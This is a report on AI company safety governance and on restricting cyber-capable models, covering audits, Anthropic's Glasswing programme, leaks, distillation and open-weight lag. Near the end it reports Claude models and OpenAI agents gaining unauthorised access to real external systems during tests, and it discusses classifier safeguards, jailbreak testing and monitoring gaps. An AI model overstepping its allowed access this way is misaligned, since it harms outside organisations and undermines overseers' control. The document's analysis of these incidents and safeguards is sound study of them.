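| Governance | Who decides, what they know and whether warnings reach the board | Whether the technical controls work |

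A company might be tempted to do only governance audits because they are the cheapest and stay current longest. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017, but attackers still got in through known flaws that it hadn't patched.

The company must also decide who does the audits. Its own employees can examine secret material without it leaving the company, but the public may not believe them. An outside firm has more credibility, but it knows the systems less well and may also sell consultancy to the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Anyone who moves into audit from a technical or safety team should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

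High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. The computing power used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months, so a year after an audit the company could be training with four times as much. Gomez and colleagues propose keeping annual audits for governance and other slow-changing areas, and adding a rapid six-to-eight-week review after an incident. Automated checks could run continuously on systems such as access controls.

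Auditors' conclusions also depend on what the company lets them see. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, and written procedures show how a control should work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow the procedures, and logs, code or the model itself to test the technical controls. An auditor who gets only the paperwork should say so and offer the board limited assurance.

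### An independent agency inside the company

An auditor can tell the board that a safety decision was poor, but doesn't make the decision. Caputo's proposal would directly protect the people who do. It borrows from independent US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The president can't dismiss the Fed's governors without cause, they serve staggered 14-year terms, and the bank pays its costs from interest on securities it owns instead of asking Congress for money. A president who wants a boom before an election therefore has little power over them.

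Caputo applied this to OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and to the Safety Advisory Group. The board relies on that group for much of its information, yet the chief executive appoints its members. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments, protect members from removal, and set aside money that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

Long, staggered terms keep a chief executive from replacing members quickly. When every member serves for one year, the chief executive can replace the whole group within a year without dismissing anyone. If six members served staggered six-year terms, one seat would come up each year, and replacing a majority would take four years unless people resigned. But the company would also be stuck with a poor choice for longer.

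The proposal leaves several gaps. Board ratification helps only if the directors are independent of the chief executive. The company would also have to define good cause for removal and make sure a reorganisation could not be used to get round that definition. Caputo concedes that the new bodies would slow decisions and use money that could go towards beneficial products, and notes that American law has been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons. Caputo also thinks that AI companies would still need outside regulation.

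Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and give an outsider the power to halt some of a developer's work. A supervisor paid from the pooled fund would work inside each developer with an employee's access. They would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A published list would name the actions the supervisor could halt, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox.

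The developers would agree to this by contract, and the stops on training and release would take effect only after enough of them had signed, which addresses the fear of being the only company to slow down. But the contract would be least reliable when a stop was costly, because a company could then withdraw or move the work abroad. Legislation is the proposal's eventual solution. Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted it.

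### The case for keeping safety in product teams

Separation can deprive safety staff of the information and influence they need. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, many of them made months earlier in conversations about training data or test design. A safety engineer on the product team hears those conversations and can change the plan while it is still easy to change. A reviewer in another department may get only a finished model and a launch date. Colleagues are also more likely to listen to someone who has helped them solve problems than to an inspector.

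Product teams may also take less care once another department is responsible for safety. Suppose a product team working alone catches 80% of serious flaws. Adding a safety reviewer who catches 60% of the rest should cut the share that gets through from 20% to 8%. But if the team relies on the reviewer and catches only 50% itself, 20% get through, the same share as without the reviewer.

Reviews also take time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a review of six to eight weeks would take up 38% to 51% of that interval. Meanwhile, users have to wait for the new model's improvements, which may include better safeguards. Schuett thought an internal audit might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4.

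Formally independent auditors may not stay independent in practice, because they need managers' cooperation and managers can influence them informally. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was legally separate from the energy company Enron, but it earned millions from Enron and approved Enron's misleading accounts. An auditor under managers' influence can be worse than no auditor, because the board relaxes when it hears that someone independent has checked.

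A company can also protect safety work without creating a separate department. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop production without being punished, and an AI company could give its engineers the same right. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, there is also less reason to separate safety work from product work when doing the latter makes the former much easier, because k is then negative.

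### Separate managers, shared desks

On the point about information, supporters of separation reasonably reply that a reviewer can sit with the product team and still have a different boss. The reviewer would attend the team's meetings and read its messages, while the head of safety would decide the reviewer's appraisals, pay and dismissal. Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar for outside evaluators. They would give evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, have them work continuously, and let them take unresolved concerns to an oversight body such as OpenAI's board safety committee.

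Embedding also reduces delay, because much of the checking can happen while the model is still training. The company can set a time limit for the remaining checks. The limit works only if the product team hands over what the reviewer needs, so time spent waiting for the product team shouldn't count toward it.

Under the three lines model, the people who build a product stay responsible for its risks, which partly addresses the worry about ownership. In the example above, the company would have to hold the team to its original 80%. It could mark the team down for flaws the reviewer finds, but the team would then have a reason to hide them. A right to stop work, like Toyota's, would also help, but it wouldn't replace a separate reviewer. A worker on a car line can see a badly fitted door, but finding a dangerous ability in a model may take weeks of searching, which a bonus for launches discourages.

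Capture is harder to deal with, and embedding reviewers in product teams may make it worse. A reviewer who eats lunch with the product team will find it harder to stop the team's launch, even if someone outside the team writes the reviewer's appraisal. The company can rotate reviewers between teams every year or two, but each move loses some of the knowledge that justified embedding them. Rotating staff between safety and product jobs is riskier, because a reviewer may be judging the work of a future boss.

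Outside auditors are another check. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for them on the grounds that companies "grading their own homework" has worked badly in many industries. But outside auditors need repeat business and know less about how the company works. A company could reasonably use both embedded reviewers, to find problems early, and outside auditors, to check whether those reviewers have become too friendly with the teams they review.

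## Restricted-access programmes in practice

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known case of a developer holding back a language model for fear of misuse. In February OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million weights. It published the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already published a copy of about the same size. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so the episode is weak evidence about the models that developers restrict now.

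### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. It had already found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

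Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. It launched the programme with 11 partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; Apple; Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, secure devices, and stage attacks on systems to find weak points.

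Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations to help volunteers respond.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The additions brought the total to about 200, and Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

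### One model in two versions

In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that a public release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

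Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions and conceded that some of the flagged requests were harmless. Anthropic gave Glasswing members Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps the traffic from both for 30 days.

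The public version's safety depends on its classifiers. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. That is decent evidence of robustness, and Anthropic must already have had much of it on June 2, when it said the safeguards still had to be developed. Outsiders can't tell whether the last tests finished that week or the company lowered its standard.

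The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions for part of June, and Anthropic has since released successors to each. In November, the company paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

### From invited partners to applicants

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme that security workers can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which relax the safeguards by different amounts.

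| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

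Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier. Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

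Photo identification makes it harder for a rejected applicant to return under another name. The requirements to carry out background checks and replace access keys are weaker, because organisations only have to attest that they meet them. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April about 50 organisations could use one. By October independent researchers with a passport could apply, and might get an answer in two days. Access widened in steps, as one would expect when a company can relax a limit gradually. Each step may still have been sensible, because restricting access brings less benefit as rivals catch up.

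OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits individuals who verify their identity and companies that request access for a team. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* describes one model that vetted members received, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software, the form in which programs run on a computer, without the source code. This helps investigators, who usually have malware only in compiled form, but it would also help an attacker search for flaws in commercial software whose source code is secret. OpenAI later gave vetted researchers the less guarded version of GPT-5.5.

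Biology programmes are less developed. In June, Anthropic announced that a small number of researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. Other users would get Opus 4.8's answers to most biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic was worried partly because its models had beaten specialised protein models in a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This task matters for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later changed the safeguards to block fewer harmless questions, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

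The argument for a head start is also weaker in biology. Microsoft can send a patch to every Windows computer, but vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute. The main reason to admit biologists early is the value of their research.

Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, on different grounds. In November 2024 it published the model's code but gave the weights only to academics who applied, for non-commercial work. This rule did more to exclude drug companies than dangerous users. It also protected the business of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that was developing drugs with the model.

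### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing has the most detailed public record. Anthropic reported in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

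Outsiders can't check most of the partners' totals. Anthropic's public record covers only the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record leaves out flaws companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. Anthropic (2026) publishes the record's counts on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved some of the figures from May.

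| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number waiting for a patch tripled over that period. Some of the 4,458 reports may be wrong, and many were recent, so the maintainers are probably faster than the table suggests.

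Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) relays a less favourable count based on this ledger by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries left 5,276 flaws. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, and 193 as not yet reported.

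Cornelißen compared this count with the dashboard and found that both figures for fixes were genuine. The 629 covers every reported flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed". The choice of measure also affects the trend. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September and only 15 fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provided the starting point, a count of 202 fixed entries in the ledger. By the dashboard's broader measure, maintainers patched another 532 flaws between May and November, though the two dashboard counts don't show how many of those patches came after September. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck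 sells data on vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, and Anthropic sells the model.

The dashboard also shows a backlog at the review stage. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or 17%, and confirmed 94% of those. The 94% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix, and it can't be assumed to hold for the other 83%. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

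Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a free scanning service that the company began to get round its shortage of reviewers. Projects that sign up receive findings directly and have to check them themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl has been inspected so much that new flaws may be unusually hard to find in it, but false reports still leave volunteers less time to patch real flaws.

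VulnCheck also counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them, which it took as a sign that the danger had been oversold. The low number could also mean that the programme worked and defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The count also excludes thousands of flaws whose details are still secret.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. More criminals would have had the model, but so would more defenders, and some unauthorised users got access despite the restrictions. Comparing attacks before and after April wouldn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because other companies' models were improving at the same time.

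### Why a head start depends on fixing

Suppose a restricted model finds 10,000 flaws, attackers get an equally good model 26 weeks later, and maintainers can fix 50 flaws a week. When the attackers catch up, maintainers have fixed 1,300 flaws and 8,700 remain. If the restricted model had found 20,000, maintainers would still have fixed only 1,300. Doubling either the repair rate or the head start would have fixed another 1,300. Doubling the head start is much harder for one company to arrange.

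In these invented numbers, every flaw counts equally. If maintainers fix the worst ones first, 1,300 repairs could remove far more than 13% of the danger. Anthropic does prioritise flaws of high and critical severity, but the model is poor at judging which flaws those are. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude put 91.5% of flaws in the top two severity grades, while maintainers put only 51.3% in them.

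A patch also protects only people who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed, so a patch can increase the risk to users who are slow to update.

Anthropic's spending supported finding bugs more than fixing them. Its $100 million in model credits was 25 times its $4 million in donations, although participants could also use the model to write patches, and credits for its own model cost Anthropic less than their face value. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports that security experts said repair was still the bottleneck when access widened in October.

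Whether flaws get patched may depend more on who owns the code than on which model scans it. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times the number patched in open-source software by November, though the flaws may have been less serious. Anthropic said this was because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. On this evidence, paying maintainers would do more for open-source security than giving more companies access to a better model.

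The head start is also getting shorter. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. In November it announced that, from January 2027, maintainers will usually have 30 days before it publishes a flaw in the two most serious grades and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says this is because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it may not stay private for three months. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will find the flaw anyway, but it puts more pressure on volunteers who already can't keep up, some of whom had asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

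### Who chooses the defenders, and who can check

A company that restricts a model decides which defenders get help. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products or cloud services, and their smaller competitors had to wait. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also resell Mythos Preview to participants through their clouds. Anthropic can fairly reply that a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, but such repairs don't fix software that an organisation wrote for itself, such as a small hospital's booking system.

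The fairness objection is hard to dismiss because few organisations had access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had the model then, at most 0.2% of that number. They came from a little over 15 countries, so most countries, including most poor ones, had none. The October tiers partly address this by letting individuals apply and giving small testing firms a way to get access. Others still lack the money, the certificates or a security team that could act on what the model finds. The US government also helps to review the top tier, so a foreign electricity company that wants the strongest version depends on that government as well as on Anthropic.

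Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. It could choose members by need and publish its reasons. Until such a body exists, Anthropic could at least name the organisations it admits, unless a member has a security reason to stay anonymous.

Critics also object that outsiders have to take the danger on trust. The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a publicity move and disputed that Mythos was better than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic has since published more, including a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a text) for each flaw in the ledger. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw's details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company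 hasn't changed them. This prevents it from inventing flaws afterwards, but it doesn't show that a flaw was serious.

Independent tests are better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks, and Mozilla's 271 repairs are hard to explain as hype, so the ability was real. It is less clear how far ahead Mythos was, because Anthropic acknowledged that many models on general sale could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

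Restricting access can still be good marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is powerful. The June expansion came a day after Anthropic revealed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, 2026). But Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best model while rivals competed for the same customers, which is an expensive way to advertise. The timing fits either safety or marketing as a motive, and the company may well have had both. It would be more useful to let a few sceptics run the restricted model and the best public one on the same code, and publish what each model finds.

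## How restricted capabilities spread anyway

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of outsiders were already using it after getting in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. A restricted capability can also spread when someone steals the weights, when a rival trains a model on the restricted model's answers, when an approved user misuses it, or when another developer builds an equally capable model. The developer can revoke access from an intruder or a customer who misuses the model, but it can't recall stolen weights or a rival's model.

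### The leak through a vendor

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the breach on April 21, citing documents and an anonymous source. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One of the users worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic was hosting the model. They based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

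The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reported. Its members had used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared. They reportedly used it only for harmless tasks, though outsiders can't check that. Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

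The contractor worked for Anthropic, so vetting Glasswing's members more carefully would not have helped. The members were a risk too. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. The case doesn't show that, because this group started with an insider's access. But a spy agency could also recruit an insider, and unlike this group, it would not demonstrate its access to a reporter.

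The group used the model through an interface and never had the weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. Worryingly, nobody had done so after two weeks.

### The odds of a leak

Glasswing had about 200 members by June. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). With 50 members, it would be about 39%.

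The risks are unlikely to be independent, because many organisations use the same cloud providers, login software and contractors. If half of each organisation's risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a single shared weakness that would expose all 200 at once, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls to 63%. If all the risk comes from the shared weakness, the chance is only 1%. The expected number of organisations that leak is about two a year in every case. Correlation therefore reduces the danger when a single leak is enough for a disaster, but makes less difference when the harm grows with the number of leaks.

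Revoking access quickly doesn't change the 87% chance of at least one leak a year, but it shortens each leak. With two independent leaks a year and two weeks to close each one, an outsider has access on about 7% of days. If the developer closes each leak within a day, the figure falls to about 0.5%, though an intruder can still do a lot in a day.

The 1% figure is invented, and the Mythos case suggests that counting only members gives too low a total. A developer would also have to count its own suppliers.

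### Stolen weights

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not recover the copies. The models were weak by today's standards, and Meta let anyone download their successors that July. But the leak shows that vetting does little to restrict access once approved users can download a model.

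A thief has to break in or bribe someone to steal weights that stay on a developer's own servers. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported that outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach any weights, that its monitoring caught some of the activity, and that it closed the access the same day.

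This is mildly reassuring, since a company should guard its weights more closely than its Slack messages. But these intruders reported what they had done. If a state steals a developer's weights, the developer may not notice or may not announce it, so the public record probably understates theft.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires only access to a model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. Even at 50 requests a minute, the limit for Anthropic's lowest tier in May, an account could make that many in under 15 minutes, so per-account rate limits would barely have slowed the copying.

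The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying improved the three companies' models. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, published by the legal and policy publication Just Security, says that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, "in part" through distillation. Those companies also employ strong researchers, and nobody outside them can say how much distillation contributed.

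Restricting access does help against distillation, because it keeps rivals from collecting a model's answers to train on. This protection weakened in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and began relying on its classifiers to catch attempts to copy the model.

### Misuse by approved users

The best-documented misuse involves ordinary customers, whom nobody had vetted for dangerous work. According to Just Security, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. Their hacking tools were fairly unsophisticated, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic exposed the campaign, which is evidence that a developer can detect serious abuse on its own servers, though in this case only after some attacks had succeeded.

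Even an honest user can cause problems, because vetting can establish that a user means well but not what the model will do on that user's behalf. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is about as trustworthy as an approved user can be. AISI turned the cyber safeguards off and deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

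Some approved companies also don't want the developer to keep records of confidential work. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This is better than no monitoring, but a monitor that keeps nothing from earlier sessions is even less effective than a 30-day log against misuse that is split into parts and carried out slowly.

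### Rivals who build their own

A capability can spread even if the first developer makes no mistakes. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247.

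Z.ai also restricted its model at first, giving access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. By October, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on one index of cyber ability. So the length of Anthropic's head start depended partly on Z.ai's release decision, over which Anthropic had no say.

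Moonshot tried to make its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous, and said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This seems to have had limited effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. The model might have done even better with the hacking data. It is also possible that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general skill at programming and long tasks, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

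### How long a restriction lasts

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's test score. Lee and Barry (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting back from October to March and April gives a lag of six to seven months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

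In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) instead used an index of overall ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before Raschka's count on December 3. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The 93-day estimate and the previous one both run to the date of the count, so they grow every day until a better open-weight model appears.

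The two figures differ for several reasons:

- They compare different open-weight models. Epoch's estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.
- They measure different skills. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind overall at its release by Raschka's method. But in a British and American government assessment of its hacking ability it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.
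- They compare against different closed models. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, which leaves out Mythos Preview. Epoch's index includes it.

Open-weight models don't always lag further in cybersecurity. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, found that the model, released in June, had about the same overall ability as a model from six months earlier, but the cyber ability of one from only four months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. One plausible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

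AISI's own tests are closer to real attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on that network. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-guarded company.

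The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attack on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack. When a capability reaches open-weight models later, it may therefore become available to people who couldn't have afforded the original model.

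Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and on November 4 Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview's head start over open-weight models lasted no more than about seven months.

### The developer's own use

These estimates start from a closed model's release, but its developer had it earlier. Identity checks and usage tiers apply to customers' accounts, not to the company's own researchers, who often test models with the safeguards off.

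After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

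One of the four incidents happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that no customer could have been using, because the model didn't come out until February. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and the company found it only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The remedies, better-sealed test networks and closer monitoring, slow down the staff who have to adopt them. A developer can also withhold its best model from customers while using it to write code and build the next one, so a restricted release may do little to slow the development of more dangerous models.

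### What a few months are worth

The main defence of restriction is that delay gives defenders time to prepare. Just Security concedes that restricting a release "only buys time". A June column in Lawfare argued, prematurely, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot and that it was too late to keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users. The best open-weight model in AISI's tests that summer was about level with Opus 4.6, which came before Mythos Preview's large jump in April. Open-weight models took roughly another four months to match Mythos 5.

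Defenders used some of that time well. Mozilla's 271 Firefox repairs would have been much less useful if criminals had received the model on the same day. But on November 2, two days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched.

AI has also made it cheap for attackers to develop attacks from published security fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model too weak to find a flaw by itself may still be able to exploit it once a published fix reveals where it is. The measured lag therefore overstates how long defenders have. A software maker can recover some of that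 time by shipping a fix on the day it becomes public.

By late October, people were calling a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October", according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. That reading is fair if the responders catch up. But the months of delay did little to help the schools, hospitals and utilities that Just Security describes, some of which run systems so old that no patch exists.

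## Government limits on model releases in 2026

Until June 2026, American AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their models. That month the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline for 18 days. It then approved the first customers for OpenAI's newest model one by one. Both steps came within four weeks of an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary.

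### The order of June 2

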